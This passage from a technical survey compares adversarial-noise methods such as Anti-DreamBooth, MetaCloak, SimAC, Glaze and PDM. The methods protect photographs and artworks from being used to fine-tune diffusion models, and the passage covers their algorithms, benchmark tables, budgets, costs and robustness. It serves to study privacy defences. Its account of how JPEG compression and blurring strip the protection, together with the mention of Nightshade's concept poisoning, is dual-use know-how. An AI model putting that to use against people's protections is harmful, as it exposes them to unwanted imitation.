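This is the adversarial training problem with the inner maximum replaced by a minimum. The protector alternates between training a surrogate and subtracting α · sign(g) from the perturbation.

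Lowering the loss hinders learning because the gradient is close to zero when a network already classifies a picture with confidence, so the network learns little from that picture. It becomes confident by learning which noise goes with which label, but clean pictures don't contain the noise. Liu and colleagues call this kind of easy but brittle feature a shortcut.

Noise that raises the loss can mislead training in a different way. If a perturbation makes a cat look like a dog to the surrogate, but the picture is still labelled "cat", a network trained on it may learn to associate dog features with "cat". Most protection against fine-tuning relies on a similar effect in generators. The noise raises the denoising loss by adding patterns that the model predicts badly, and fine-tuning improves the predictions by making those patterns part of what "sks" means.

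### Anti-DreamBooth

Van Le and colleagues approximate the two-level problem in two ways. Both hold a surrogate model's weights fixed during each signed step and raise its denoising loss on the perturbed photographs instead of the clean ones.

The simpler version trains a DreamBooth surrogate on a few clean photographs of the person, then takes 100 signed steps on the photographs to be published. Its weakness is that the misuser's model will train on noisy photographs, which this surrogate never sees. The other version alternates between training and signed steps for 50 rounds. Wang, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *SimAC*, give concrete counts for it: three training steps and nine signed steps per round. (They are not the Wang and colleagues who tested PhotoGuard on portraits.) If both of the trainings in a round take three steps, the first round goes as follows:

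1. Copy the surrogate, which at this point is still the original Stable Diffusion 2.1.
2. Train the copy for three steps on clean reference photographs of the person.
3. Hold the copy fixed and take nine signed steps on the photographs to be published, with a new timestep and new noise each time. The step size is 0.005, or 0.64 levels. A pixel value of 100 that moves up seven times and down twice ends at 103.2.
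4. Discard the copy and train the surrogate itself for three steps on the perturbed photographs.

The second round starts from 103.2 and the slightly trained surrogate. After 50 rounds, the photographs have had 450 signed steps, but the surrogate has trained on them for only 150 steps. The misuser trains for 1,000 steps at the same learning rate, so the surrogate's training approximates only the early part of that run.

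Van Le and colleagues tested both versions on 50 people from each of two face-photograph collections, VGGFace2 and CelebA-HQ. For each person, they protected four photographs and used four others to train the surrogate. The budget was 0.05, or about 6.4 levels. They then trained a DreamBooth model on each person's protected photographs and generated 30 pictures per prompt. The table shows the share of pictures in which a detector found no face and, for the remaining pictures, an identity score, which is the cosine similarity between the generated face and the person's real photographs in a face-recognition network.

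| Protection | VGGFace2, no face | VGGFace2, identity | CelebA-HQ, no face | CelebA-HQ, identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 0.63 | 10% | 0.68 |
| Fixed surrogate | 56% | 0.33 | 34% | 0.48 |
| Alternating | 63% | 0.33 | 31% | 0.50 |
| Fixed surrogate, targeted | 7% | 0.58 | 6% | 0.64 |
| Alternating, targeted | 7% | 0.57 | 6% | 0.64 |

Both untargeted versions clearly work. Alternating did better on VGGFace2 but slightly worse on CelebA-HQ, so the case for it is weaker than Van Le and colleagues suggest. In a survey, 40 people looked at six generated pictures for each of the 50 people in VGGFace2. Alternating protection reduced the average number of good-quality pictures from 4.72 to 0.42, and the number showing the right person from 3.70 to 1.16.

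The noise also worked against training methods that need less computation. On VGGFace2, the identity score fell from 0.52 to 0.23 with LoRA and from 0.50 to 0.12 with textual inversion.

### When the misuser's setup differs

The protector has to guess the misuser's generator, rare word and training prompt. This table shows the results on VGGFace2 when the guess was wrong. In the last row, the misuser also used the new prompt to generate the pictures.

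| Difference between protector and misuser | No face | Identity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 0.33 |
| Noise from Stable Diffusion 1.4, training on 2.1 | 62% | 0.31 |
| Noise from 1.4, training on 2.0 | 70% | 0.27 |
| Noise from 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1 in turn, training on 2.0 | 79% | 0.24 |
| "t@t" instead of "sks" | 34% | 0.30 |
| "A dslr portrait of sks person" as the training prompt | 49% | 0.37 |

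Changing the model version did not weaken the protection here, and using three versions as surrogates strengthened it. However, all of these are versions of Stable Diffusion, so the result gives little evidence about generators with a different design. Changing the rare word almost halved the share of pictures without a face, but the faces that appeared still didn't look much like the person.

In later tests, protection carried over less well between model versions. Wang and colleagues computed noise on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with their improved method and prompted the fine-tuned models for a "dslr portrait". The face detector found no face in 97% of the generated pictures when the misuser also used version 2.1, but in only 21% when the misuser used version 1.4. The identity score rose from 0.12 with version 2.1 to 0.26 with version 1.4.

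### More surrogates and random transformations

Liu and colleagues object that Anti-DreamBooth trains its copy on clean photographs before every set of signed steps, which the misuser does not do. MetaCloak starts with five surrogates trained on clean photographs for different numbers of steps, which would be 200, 400, 600, 800 and 1,000 for a full run of 1,000 steps. In each of 4,000 rounds, the program picks a surrogate, copies it and trains the copy for one step on the protected photographs. It then raises the copy's denoising loss with a signed step and trains the surrogate itself for one step.

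The extra training step lets MetaCloak adjust the noise using a model slightly further along in the misuser's fine-tuning. But the gradient still ignores how the noise influenced that step, and this dependence is what makes the two-level problem hard.

Liu and colleagues' other change is to apply random transformations, such as blurring, flipping and cropping, before computing each gradient. This technique, expectation over transformation, also produced the 3D-printed turtle. They tested both changes on VGGFace2 against a misuser who also transforms the photographs before training. They measured a face detector's average confidence that a generated picture contains a face, so lower is better. Most of the improvement came from the transformations. The average was 0.88 for Anti-DreamBooth, 0.79 with only the pool of surrogates, 0.52 with only the transformations and 0.43 with both.

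MetaCloak also worked on Replicate, an online service that trains models on uploaded pictures. The face score fell from 0.99 to 0.22 when the service retrained the full model. With LoRA, the noise caused only some degradation. Liu and colleagues suggest that LoRA may be less likely to overfit to the noise because it trains fewer parameters.

### Choosing the timesteps

Anti-DreamBooth draws its timesteps at random from the whole range. Wang and colleagues found that the pixel gradients become very small at large timesteps, where the latent is nearly all noise, with many entries below 10⁻¹⁰. They explain that the model's errors at these timesteps mostly concern the picture's broad structure, which fine-grained noise hardly affects.

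*SimAC* searches for useful timesteps before the main attack. In each round, it draws five timesteps, computes a gradient at each, and removes about 40 timesteps around the one with the smallest gradient. It also takes a signed step using the largest gradient. The search stops when no more than 100 timesteps remain, or after 50 rounds. Going from 1,000 timesteps to 100 takes at least 23 rounds, or 115 gradients.

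Wang and colleagues say that steps with tiny gradients are wasted, but the size of a gradient entry doesn't affect a signed step unless the entry is exactly zero. The problem is more likely that the signs of such small entries are unreliable, so these steps partly undo the useful ones, though the remedy is the same either way.

*SimAC* also adds a second term to the loss, the squared distance between the clean and perturbed pictures' features in three late layers of the denoising network. With both changes, 20 rounds protected pictures about as well as 50 rounds of Anti-DreamBooth.

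### Sampling the prompt

Wan, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt-Agnostic Adversarial Perturbation for Customized Diffusion Models*, treat the prompt as another random quantity, like the timestep. They start from the numerical representation c₀ of a reference prompt and adjust it for up to 20 steps to lower the denoising loss, which gives a representation c* that fits the picture better. Each of the 50 signed steps then uses a prompt drawn from a Gaussian distribution centred on c*, with variance

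σ² = ‖c₀ − c*‖² / (2 · [L(c₀) − L(c*)]).

If the adjustment covers a squared distance of 4, the variance is 20 when the loss falls by 0.1 and 2 when it falls by 1. The method therefore samples more widely when the loss depends weakly on the prompt.

Estimating the variance makes a fairly small difference. On VGGFace2, the detector found no face in 67% of pictures with the estimated variance, compared with 60% to 65% with four fixed values. The sampled representations may not match prompts that anyone would write, so the main evidence for the method is its performance on ten real test prompts.

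### Targets and angles

In the toy model, a shared target would stop the perturbations from cancelling out. Van Le and colleagues tried targeted versions, using a photograph of another person as the target, but these barely worked. *Targeted Attack Improves Protection against Unauthorized Diffusion Customization* (2023) presents ACE as the first targeted attack on diffusion models to beat untargeted ones. ACE uses ordinary PGD with a chosen target and takes five fine-tuning steps per iteration, following Anti-DreamBooth. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *RotGuard* that the target is meant to cause consistent errors in the model's predictions.

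*RotGuard* optimises its noise without any fine-tuning. Its surrogate is a version of IP-Adapter, an add-on that feeds features of a reference photograph into a generator without training on the person. Xiong and colleagues examined the query vectors in the cross-attention layers, which help determine how much each part of the new picture draws on the reference. Rotating all these vectors together preserved the person's identity, but rotating each one independently weakened it. So they optimise the noise to change the angles between the vectors.

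The attack takes 100 signed steps within a budget of 8/255 and maximises a weighted sum of three terms:

- the distance between the clean and protected photographs in CLIP and in a face-recognition network
- the change in the cosines between pairs of query vectors
- the same measure of change for the reference photograph's contribution to the noise prediction.

Noise that works well on a frozen model can do little once a misuser fine-tunes the model on the protected pictures. The identity score fell by 58% on the surrogate (from 0.608 to 0.253), but by only 10% on DreamBooth (from 0.636 to 0.574). IDGuardian, a defence designed for models with and without fine-tuning, lowered the DreamBooth score further, to 0.541.

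### Comparing the methods

The table gives one result for each method against DreamBooth. The measures differ, so only figures in the same row are comparable. A higher share of pictures without a face means better protection, as does a lower value on the other measures. The last two rows come from Xiong and colleagues, who did not test Anti-DreamBooth.

| Method | Measure | Unprotected | Anti-DreamBooth | New method |
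|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaCloak | Face score, VGGFace2 | 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| *SimAC* | No face, CelebA-HQ | – | 77% | 87% |
| Prompt-agnostic | CLIP similarity, CelebA-HQ, ten prompts | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| ACE | Identity score | 0.64 | – | 0.59 |
| *RotGuard* | Identity score | 0.64 | – | 0.57 |

Other measures sometimes reverse these rankings. In the MetaCloak test, where the misuser did not transform the photographs, Anti-DreamBooth had a better identity score than MetaCloak on VGGFace2 (−0.34 against −0.05). *SimAC* raised the identity score slightly, from 0.28 to 0.31, for the prompt in the table, but lowered it for the three prompts that neither the protector nor the misuser had used in training. ACE and *RotGuard* did not have equal budgets either. The reported picture quality corresponds to a typical change of 8.0 levels per pixel value for ACE and 5.5 for *RotGuard*.

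Results from different papers are even harder to compare. On CelebA-HQ, Anti-DreamBooth raised the share of pictures without a face from 10% to 31% in Van Le and colleagues' test. Wang and colleagues measured 77% for the same method and prompt, with a budget of 16/255 (8 levels if they kept Anti-DreamBooth's pixel scale) and five photographs per person instead of four. Liu and colleagues used a budget of 11/255 and found a face score of 0.81 both with and without Anti-DreamBooth. These differences are larger than most reported improvements, so a new method's gain is most informative when the same study also tests the older method.

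### When some pictures are clean

These tests assume that all of the misuser's photographs are protected. Van Le and colleagues also ran tests in which they replaced some of the four protected photographs with clean ones, and Liu and colleagues did the same for MetaCloak.

| Protected pictures out of four | Anti-DreamBooth, no face | Anti-DreamBooth, identity | MetaCloak, face score |
|---|---|---|---|
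| 4 | 63% | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 50% | 0.43 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 29% | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 8% | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| 0 | 7% | 0.63 | 0.96 |

One clean photograph removed a third of Anti-DreamBooth's effect on the identity score, and two removed two thirds. The toy model predicts smaller losses of a quarter with one and half with two. Van Le and colleagues describe the defence as still effective with two clean photographs, which seems to overstate the remaining protection. MetaCloak lost most of its effect on the face score with one clean photograph. That test probably covered few people, since MetaCloak's average face score was 0.07 there and 0.30 in the main experiment, but the drop in protection is too large to dismiss.

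A clean photograph has this much influence because the misuser's training uses it so often. With 1,000 steps and two pictures per step, training on four photographs uses each one about 500 times. The clean photograph shows what the person looks like without the noise, so the model no longer has to learn the noise as part of the person's appearance.

Most people already have unprotected photographs online, and friends may post more. Van Le and colleagues suggest that social media companies could protect every picture, with support from lawmakers. That would cover new uploads, but not photographs that someone who would misuse them has already saved.

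## Visible noise and computing time

If social media companies protected every uploaded photograph, they would have to compute a separate attack for each one, and each photograph would carry some noise. Noise and computing time also matter to a single user. A larger noise budget usually protects a photograph better but makes the noise more visible, and the more elaborate attacks take hours on a computer without a graphics card.

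### What a budget does to a picture

PSNR, which researchers use to compare edited pictures, also measures how far a protected picture departs from its original. For 8-bit pictures it is

PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(255/d) decibels (dB),

where d is the typical (root-mean-square) change per pixel value, in levels. PSNR is lowest when every pixel value uses its full budget, so that d = ε. This worst case is about 42 dB at 2/255, 36 dB at 4/255, 30 dB at 8/255 and 24 dB at 16/255. Each doubling of the budget costs 6 dB. Real noise scores somewhat better, because many values stop short of the limit. Values spread evenly between −ε and ε, as in PGD's random start, have a typical change of ε/√3, which adds 4.8 dB.

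PSNR doesn't depend on where the changes fall. Suppose the pixel values in a patch of sky have a standard deviation of 1 level, and those in a patch of tree bark 40 levels. Random changes of plus or minus 8 levels raise these figures to 8.1 and 40.8. The sky's contrast grows eightfold and the bark's by 2%, although both patches have a PSNR of 30 dB. People therefore notice the same noise much more in skies, smooth skin and flat cartoon colours.

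Ahn, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Protection against Style Imitation from Diffusion Models*, weaken the noise where a change would be easy to see, using maps based on brightness, local contrast and texture. Added to PhotoGuard's encoder attack on paintings, their full method reduced DISTS, a measure of visible difference, from 0.212 to 0.157. The FID of the imitations fell from 299 to 281, so protection became slightly weaker. Just reducing the strength of PhotoGuard's noise gave a DISTS of 0.181 and an FID of 278, more than half of the improvement in visibility for about the same loss of protection. The maps and other additions also tripled the computing time, from 10 to 30 seconds per picture.

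### Eight methods at four budgets

Ye, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Protections for Diffusion Personalization*, compared eight methods on portraits of 50 people from VGGFace2 and 50 groups of artworks from WikiArt, each group by a single artist. For each person or group, they protected four pictures and trained a DreamBooth model on them. Every method took steps of one level and was tested with noise budgets of 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255.

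The table gives results for portraits. A lower LPIPS means less visible noise, and a higher FID means better protection.

| Method | LPIPS, 4/255 | LPIPS, 16/255 | FID, 4/255 | FID, 8/255 | FID, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | 0.080 | 0.430 | 270 | 330 | 403 |
| Anti-DreamBooth, fixed surrogate | 0.120 | 0.412 | 280 | 313 | 362 |
| Anti-DreamBooth, alternating | 0.121 | 0.463 | 289 | 339 | 417 |
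| MetaCloak | 0.064 | 0.444 | 275 | 373 | 449 |
| Mist | 0.067 | 0.430 | 285 | 376 | 439 |
| PhotoGuard | 0.068 | 0.433 | 266 | 355 | 422 |
| Score distillation | 0.071 | 0.447 | 277 | 367 | 443 |
| *SimAC* | 0.089 | 0.389 | 324 | 356 | 393 |

The best method depends on the noise budget. *SimAC* has the highest FID at 4/255 but almost the lowest at 16/255, where MetaCloak has the highest. On artworks, score distillation, Mist and *SimAC* did best when averaged over the budgets, with FIDs of 410 to 414, compared with 321 without protection.

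It is less clear how much any method achieves at 4/255, because Ye and colleagues give two FIDs for models trained on clean portraits, 200 and 283. If 283 is right, only *SimAC* had a clear effect at that budget. But 200 is more plausible, because the quality scores given with 283 would mean that several kinds of protective noise improved the generated pictures.

Noise from different methods can also differ in visibility under the same budget. At 16/255, PSNR ranged from 27.1 to 29.0 dB, which corresponds to typical changes of 11.2 and 9.1 levels. (These budgets must be on the 0-to-1 scale, since on a scale from −1 to 1, 16/255 would limit changes to eight levels, which could not produce a typical change of nine.) At 4/255, five other methods had a lower LPIPS than *SimAC*, although Ye and colleagues conclude that its noise is especially hard to see at low budgets. *SimAC*'s noise was the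 least visible by LPIPS only at 16/255, where it also protected less than most of the other methods.

The effect of the noise also varies widely between pictures, which averages don't show. When Ahn and colleagues protected 20 artworks with PhotoGuard, the noise had no effect on imitations of some of them.

### Choosing a budget

Xiong and colleagues tested *RotGuard* with noise budgets of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255, keeping all other settings unchanged. They chose 8/255 because 4/255 was too small to disrupt the features that identify a person sufficiently, and 16/255 increased the visible distortion.

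Park, Kang and Ahn (2026) give figures for a finer range of budgets in *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization*. They ran signed PGD on photographs of ten people, then used LoRA to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the protected photographs. Their face score is the identity score with faceless pictures counted as zero, and a lower score means better protection. Without protection, the score was 0.406.

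| Budget | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face score | 0.405 | 0.338 | 0.134 | 0.069 | 0.035 |

The smallest budget had no effect, and most of the protection came from raising the budget from 4/255 to 8/255. These budgets are probably half as large as they look, so 12/255 would be 6 brightness levels rather than 12. Park and colleagues give their step sizes on the −1-to-1 scale, and in their tests AdvDM's noise at 12/255 has a typical change of only 4.5 levels. In Ye and colleagues' tests, AdvDM's typical change was about 60% of the budget, which would be over seven levels if 12/255 meant 12 levels.

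Whether a larger noise budget helps depends on the loss. With another loss, which pulled the model's prediction error towards an exact target, the face score was still 0.316 at a budget of 16/255.

### Perceptual budgets

Glaze replaces the limit on each pixel value with a limit on LPIPS. According to *Glaze* (2023), the program first uses an image generator to repaint the artwork in another style, such as Van Gogh's. It then looks for a perturbation that gives the original the same features as the repainted version:

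minimise ‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(x_style)‖² + w · max(LPIPS(x, x + δ) − p, 0).

Φ is the generator's feature extractor, x_style is the repainted artwork, p is the budget and w is a weight. The second term is zero while the noise stays within the budget and grows steadily beyond it. Because the optimization only balances this penalty against the first term, the final noise can slightly exceed p, whereas signed PGD would clip any excess at once.

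Glaze also replaces signed steps with 500 steps of the Adam optimiser, so a pixel value whose gradient keeps changing sign moves less at each step.

The developers asked 1,156 artists whether they would post protected versions of sample artworks in place of the originals. More than 92% were willing at p = 0.05, and about a third were willing at p = 0.2, where the noise is clearly visible. Artists rated the protection successful in 93.3% of cases at 0.05 and only slightly more, 96.1%, at 0.2.

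*Nightshade* (2023) describes a tool for corrupting what a model learns about a whole concept, such as "dog". The tool uses the same kind of penalty, with an LPIPS budget of 0.07 and 500 Adam steps.

### Aiming the noise at one region

A portrait's owner mostly cares about the face, so noise in the background may seem unnecessary. *Visual-Friendly Concept Protection via Selective Adversarial Perturbations* (Mi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents VCPro, which lets the owner mark the important region with a mask. VCPro raises the denoising error inside the mask and lowers it outside. It also penalises coarse, low-frequency changes, which people notice more easily than fine ones.

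The mask applies only to the loss, so signed steps can still add noise anywhere in the image. Mi and colleagues tested a strict version that allows noise only inside the mask. The table gives results on VGGFace2 at a budget of 8/255, after the misuser trained a DreamBooth model. Overall quality runs from 1 (bad) to 5 (perfect), and lower values in the last two columns mean better protection.

| Protection | PSNR of protected picture | Overall quality of generated pictures | Quality of generated faces |
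|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.95 | 0.38 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 32.4 dB | 1.03 | 0.26 |
| VCPro | 35.3 dB | 2.06 | 0.21 |
| VCPro, noise only inside the mask | 36.6 dB | 2.68 | 0.31 |

VCPro uses weaker noise than Anti-DreamBooth, but spoils the faces slightly more and the rest of the picture much less. Confining the noise strictly to the mask gains 1.3 dB but loses more than half of the effect on faces. Strict limits also work badly for artistic style, because the model can learn the style from the clean parts. When Ahn and colleagues put noise only on the central or facial area of paintings, the FID of the imitations was 260, compared with 299 for noise everywhere.

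In a survey of 50 people, VCPro's portraits from VGGFace2 won between 68% and 90% of votes for visual quality against each of five other methods. Participants also recognised 97% of the pictures generated after VCPro protection as synthetic. That figure is hard to interpret because they did not judge pictures from unprotected models, which people may often recognise as synthetic too.

The penalty on visible change also makes the noise depend less on the budget. When the budget quadrupled from 4/255 to 16/255, VCPro's PSNR fell from 36.5 to 32.6 dB, which means the typical change rose only from 3.8 to 6.0 levels.

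### Counting passes through the networks

Almost all the computing time goes into forward and backward passes through the networks. An encoder attack with 100 signed steps needs 100 forward and 100 backward passes through the encoder. A denoising attack adds 100 of each through the much larger denoising network. The score-distillation shortcut skips the 100 backward passes through that network.

Anti-DreamBooth's alternating attack also has to train the surrogate and a temporary copy of it. In Park and colleagues' test, the attack ran 50 rounds of six signed steps, or 300 per photograph. If the surrogate and the copy each train for three steps per round, this adds 300 training steps per person, each with at least one forward and one backward pass.

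The table compares the attacks on a 512 × 512 picture. The pass counts, memory and first column of times come from Park and colleagues, who used an RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card. The other times come from *Nearly Zero-Cost Protection Against Mimicry by Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024), which used an A100 and the processor of an Apple M1 Max, and may have used different numbers of steps.

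| Attack | Encoder passes | Denoising network passes | Memory | RTX 5090 | A100 | M1 Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard, encoder attack | 200 | 0 | 4.9 GB | 4.3 s | 7 s | 6 min |
| Score distillation | 200 | 100 | 4.6 GB | 5.5 s | 24 s | 24 min |
| AdvDM | 200 | 200 | 5.1 GB | 11.1 s | 35 s | 20 min |
| Anti-DreamBooth, alternating | 600 | 600, plus training | 14.6 GB | 92 s | 225 s | 2 h |

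The counts explain the RTX 5090 times well. Anti-DreamBooth takes 92 seconds, of which about 61 are preparation done once per person and 32 are spent on the photograph itself. Those 32 seconds are close to three times AdvDM's 11.1 seconds, as expected with three times as many signed steps. Anti-DreamBooth protects four photographs of one person in about 188 seconds, or 47 seconds each. MetaCloak, which trains a pool of surrogates, needs 28 minutes for a single photograph.

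Anti-DreamBooth cannot run on a graphics card with 8 GB of memory at these settings, because it trains the denoising network and has to store gradients for its weights. Glaze took 1.2 minutes per artwork on a Titan RTX, an older graphics card, and 7.3 minutes on an Intel i7 processor.

### Computing the noise in advance

The fastest option is to optimise one noise pattern over many pictures and add it to every new one. Adding it requires no gradients, but the pattern cannot adapt to each picture. In a test against LoRA, such a universal pattern gave an FID of 208, compared with 228 for PGD on each picture.

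*Nearly Zero-Cost Protection* introduces FastProtect, a method that prepares several patterns. It sorts the training pictures into four groups by their latents, then optimises one pattern for each group and one shared by all pictures. For a new picture, the program runs the encoder once, finds the nearest group and adds that group's pattern and the shared one. This raised the FID to 226, almost equal to PGD's. A better loss and a choice of three target pictures raised it to 239. The program also weakens the noise where it is easy to see, as measured by LPIPS. Protection takes 0.04 seconds on the A100 and 2.9 seconds on the M1 Max.

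### PDM: a diffusion model that draws the noise

Park and colleagues train a network to produce a new perturbation for each picture. Their protective diffusion model (PDM) is itself a small diffusion model, with 36 million parameters. It generates each perturbation in 50 denoising steps, with the clean picture as an extra input. Its training has three stages:

1. Signed PGD acts as the teacher. It protects 10,000 pictures, half of them faces and half artworks, with between 50 and 250 steps each. The loss pushes the target model's prediction error in one fixed direction.
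2. PDM learns to generate perturbations like the teacher's, using the ordinary training method for diffusion models.
3. PDM then generates perturbations of its own, and training adjusts its weights to improve the teacher's loss directly. Before each measurement, the program may compress, resize or add noise to the protected picture, so that PDM learns noise that survives such changes.

The last stage matters because a network that only imitates PGD performs worse than PGD itself. To save memory, the program backpropagates through two randomly chosen denoising steps instead of all 50.

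Once trained, PDM protects a picture in 1.04 seconds on the RTX 5090, using 2.8 GB of memory. It needs 50 forward passes through its own small network and no backward passes. Park and colleagues compared it with nine other methods on 20 people and 20 artists, with four pictures for each. The nine include CAAT, which trains part of the model's attention layers during the attack, and RID, an earlier trained network that produces its noise in one pass. Lower values are better in every column.

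| Method | Time | LPIPS, faces | Face score | Similarity to the artist's style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.443 | 0.379 |
| PhotoGuard | 4.3 s | 0.226 | 0.151 | 0.254 |
| Mist | 11.3 s | 0.224 | 0.152 | 0.263 |
| Score distillation | 5.5 s | 0.174 | 0.498 | 0.293 |
| AdvDM | 11.1 s | 0.219 | 0.345 | 0.359 |
| ACE | 33.6 s | 0.198 | 0.185 | 0.329 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 92.4 s | 0.221 | 0.311 | 0.324 |
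| CAAT | 29.9 s | 0.221 | 0.346 | 0.351 |
| MetaCloak | 1,667 s | 0.240 | 0.331 | 0.330 |
| RID | 0.26 s | 0.219 | 0.362 | 0.374 |
| PDM | 1.04 s | 0.244 | 0.061 | 0.156 |
| PDM, weaker noise | 1.04 s | 0.191 | 0.084 | 0.207 |

At full strength, PDM's noise is the most visible on faces, so the last row, where its noise is scaled down, is the fairer comparison. There, PDM's noise is less visible than that of every other method except score distillation, and PDM still protects best on both faces and artworks. RID's developers trained it only on faces, so its figure for artworks is not very informative.

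PDM's lead comes mainly from its loss. On the ten people in the budget test, 100 steps of signed PGD with the same loss gave a face score of 0.069, against 0.070 for PDM. The trained network's advantage over PGD is speed, since PGD took 10.4 seconds.

Generating the noise gradually also helps. When Park and colleagues trained the same network to output its noise in a single pass, the identity score rose from 0.118 to 0.138 and the similarity to the artist's style from 0.145 to 0.228. Five denoising steps are enough to beat all nine other methods and take 0.16 seconds.

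### When to train a generator and when to run PGD

Training PDM took about 34 hours of computing on one graphics card, half of it for the teacher's perturbations. Each picture then takes 9.4 seconds less than with the teacher, so the time saved exceeds the training time after about 13,000 pictures. A website would process that many quickly, and one person with a photo album, who would not, can use a network that someone else has trained. Because the network needs little memory, it can run on much cheaper hardware.

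A trained generator suits protecting many similar pictures against a fixed target model. PDM was trained using Stable Diffusion 1.5, one loss and one budget. PGD can run against a different editor or with a new loss as soon as the gradients are available, while a generator needs new training and usually new examples from PGD. The same applies to noise for a particular editing instruction or a hand-drawn mask, neither of which PDM takes as input.

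PGD can also improve noise that a faster method has produced. Running 25 steps of PGD from FastProtect's patterns gave clearly better protection than the patterns alone, while PGD from scratch needed 100 steps to match them. Further PGD steps from a PDM sample changed the protection very little.

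## Whether the noise survives processing, removal and newer models

A protected picture rarely reaches a misuser unchanged, because websites shrink and compress uploads. The misuser can also blur, clean or redraw the picture before using it. Kurakin and colleagues found in 2016 that such processing often destroys the effect of noise from repeated signed steps.

### Why fine noise is fragile

Rounding to whole brightness levels does little harm to the noise, because it moves each value by at most half a level. Shrinking or blurring a picture can do much more, because it averages neighbouring pixels. Averaging pairs of pixels completely removes a high-frequency pattern, such as changes of +8, −8, +8 and −8 to four pixels in a row, but preserves a low-frequency one, such as +8 on eight pixels in a row and −8 on the next eight. Random changes of plus or minus 8 contain all frequencies equally.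 Averaging them over 2 × 2 blocks halves their typical size to 4 levels, and a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of one pixel reduces it to about 2.3.

A signed step changes each pixel value according to its own gradient entry, so neighbouring pixels need not change together. According to *GAP-Diff* (Zhu, Pang and colleagues, 2025), existing protection against fine-tuning concentrates its noise in the high frequencies, which JPEG compression reduces most.

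A JPEG encoder converts the picture into one brightness channel and two colour channels, and usually stores the colour channels at a lower resolution. It cuts each channel into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and uses the discrete cosine transform (DCT) to express each block as a weighted sum of 64 wave patterns, from uniform to very fine. The encoder then divides each pattern's coefficient by a number from a table and rounds the result. The numbers are generally larger for finer patterns, so rounding tends to remove small changes to those patterns.

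At quality 75, JPEG's standard table rounds the coarsest brightness coefficient to a multiple of 8 and the finest to a multiple of 50. Random changes of plus or minus 8 to each pixel's brightness typically change each coefficient by about 8. If the clean coefficients are already such multiples, the change to the coarsest survives rounding when it exceeds 4, which happens about 62% of the time. The change to the finest must exceed 25, which happens about 0.2% of the time.

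Zhao, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Can Protective Perturbation Safeguard Personal Data from Being Exploited by Stable Diffusion?*, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion with LoRA on photographs of faces. The generated faces had an FID of 120 when the photographs were clean and 425 when they carried AdvDM's noise. Compressing the protected photographs as JPEGs lowered the FID to 130, and blurring them lowered it to 119, so either method removed almost all of the protection.

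Park and colleagues ran similar tests on ten people with several methods, including PDM, their trained noise generator. The table gives their face score, where lower means better protection.

| Processing before fine-tuning | Unprotected | PhotoGuard | Anti-DreamBooth | MetaCloak | PDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.406 | 0.172 | 0.308 | 0.321 | 0.070 |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 0.420 | 0.408 | 0.399 | 0.338 | 0.123 |
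| Shrinking to half size (bilinear) | 0.415 | 0.404 | 0.366 | 0.339 | 0.176 |
| WebP, quality 75 | 0.437 | 0.453 | 0.420 | 0.404 | 0.221 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.400 | 0.416 | 0.379 | 0.323 | 0.165 |

The unprotected scores vary by almost 0.04 between rows, so smaller differences mean little. PhotoGuard lost almost all of its effect in every test. MetaCloak, which computes its noise under random transformations, had a weak effect to begin with and kept most of it except under WebP. PDM's training included JPEG, resizing and added noise, but its protection also partly survived WebP and blur, which were not in the training. When Park and colleagues left random processing out of the training, the score after JPEG was 0.209 instead of 0.123.

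### Noise built to survive compression

In their 2020 work on face editors, Ruiz and colleagues applied a different type or strength of blur before computing each gradient, so that the noise would work even if the protector didn't know which blur the misuser would use. This is a form of expectation over transformation. Zhao and colleagues gained very little when they added random transformations to AdvDM. The FID rose from 130 to 137 after JPEG and from 119 to 126 after blur.

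JPEG poses a particular problem for gradient methods because it rounds numbers. A small change in the input usually leaves a rounded number the same, so the derivative of rounding is zero almost everywhere and gives no useful gradient. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) reports that JPEG removes 60–80% of the protective signal, and it treats the derivative as 1. *FaceShield* (2025), a defence against face-swapping, filters the high frequencies out of the noise instead.

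*GAP-Diff* replaces JPEG's rounding with a simpler operation that has a gradient. In each block, it keeps the 25 coarsest of the 64 brightness coefficients and the 9 coarsest in each colour channel, and sets the rest to zero. Zhu and colleagues use this imitation of JPEG to train a network that generates noise for a new face in one pass. They train the network to raise the diffusion model's prediction error both with and without the imitation compression.

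Their main test compressed all protected photographs at quality 70 before DreamBooth training. The noise budget was 16/255.

| Protection | VGGFace2, no face | VGGFace2, identity | CelebA-HQ, no face | CelebA-HQ, identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0.61 | 7% | 0.63 |
| PhotoGuard | 6% | 0.55 | 6% | 0.53 |
| Mist | 15% | 0.46 | 12% | 0.50 |
| *SimAC* | 19% | 0.49 | 26% | 0.51 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 23% | 0.41 | 41% | 0.42 |
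| MetaCloak | 32% | 0.44 | – | – |
| *GAP-Diff* | 78% | 0.25 | 79% | 0.28 |

*GAP-Diff* is far ahead on both measures. *SimAC* does better than Anti-DreamBooth without compression but worse with compression. *SimAC* favours the timesteps at which the model works on fine detail, so its noise may be finer.

Bala, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *DCT-Shield*, avoid the rounding problem by adding the noise after the rounding. They solve

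minimise ‖E(decode(q + δ))‖₂, subject to −1 ≤ δᵢ ≤ 1 for every coefficient i,

where q holds the clean picture's rounded coefficients, "decode" turns coefficients back into a picture, and E is the generator's encoder. PGD takes 1,000 steps of 0.1. A change of 1 is the smallest that a JPEG file can store. A 512 × 512 picture has 393,216 such coefficients, half its number of pixel values, because the colour channels have half the width and height.

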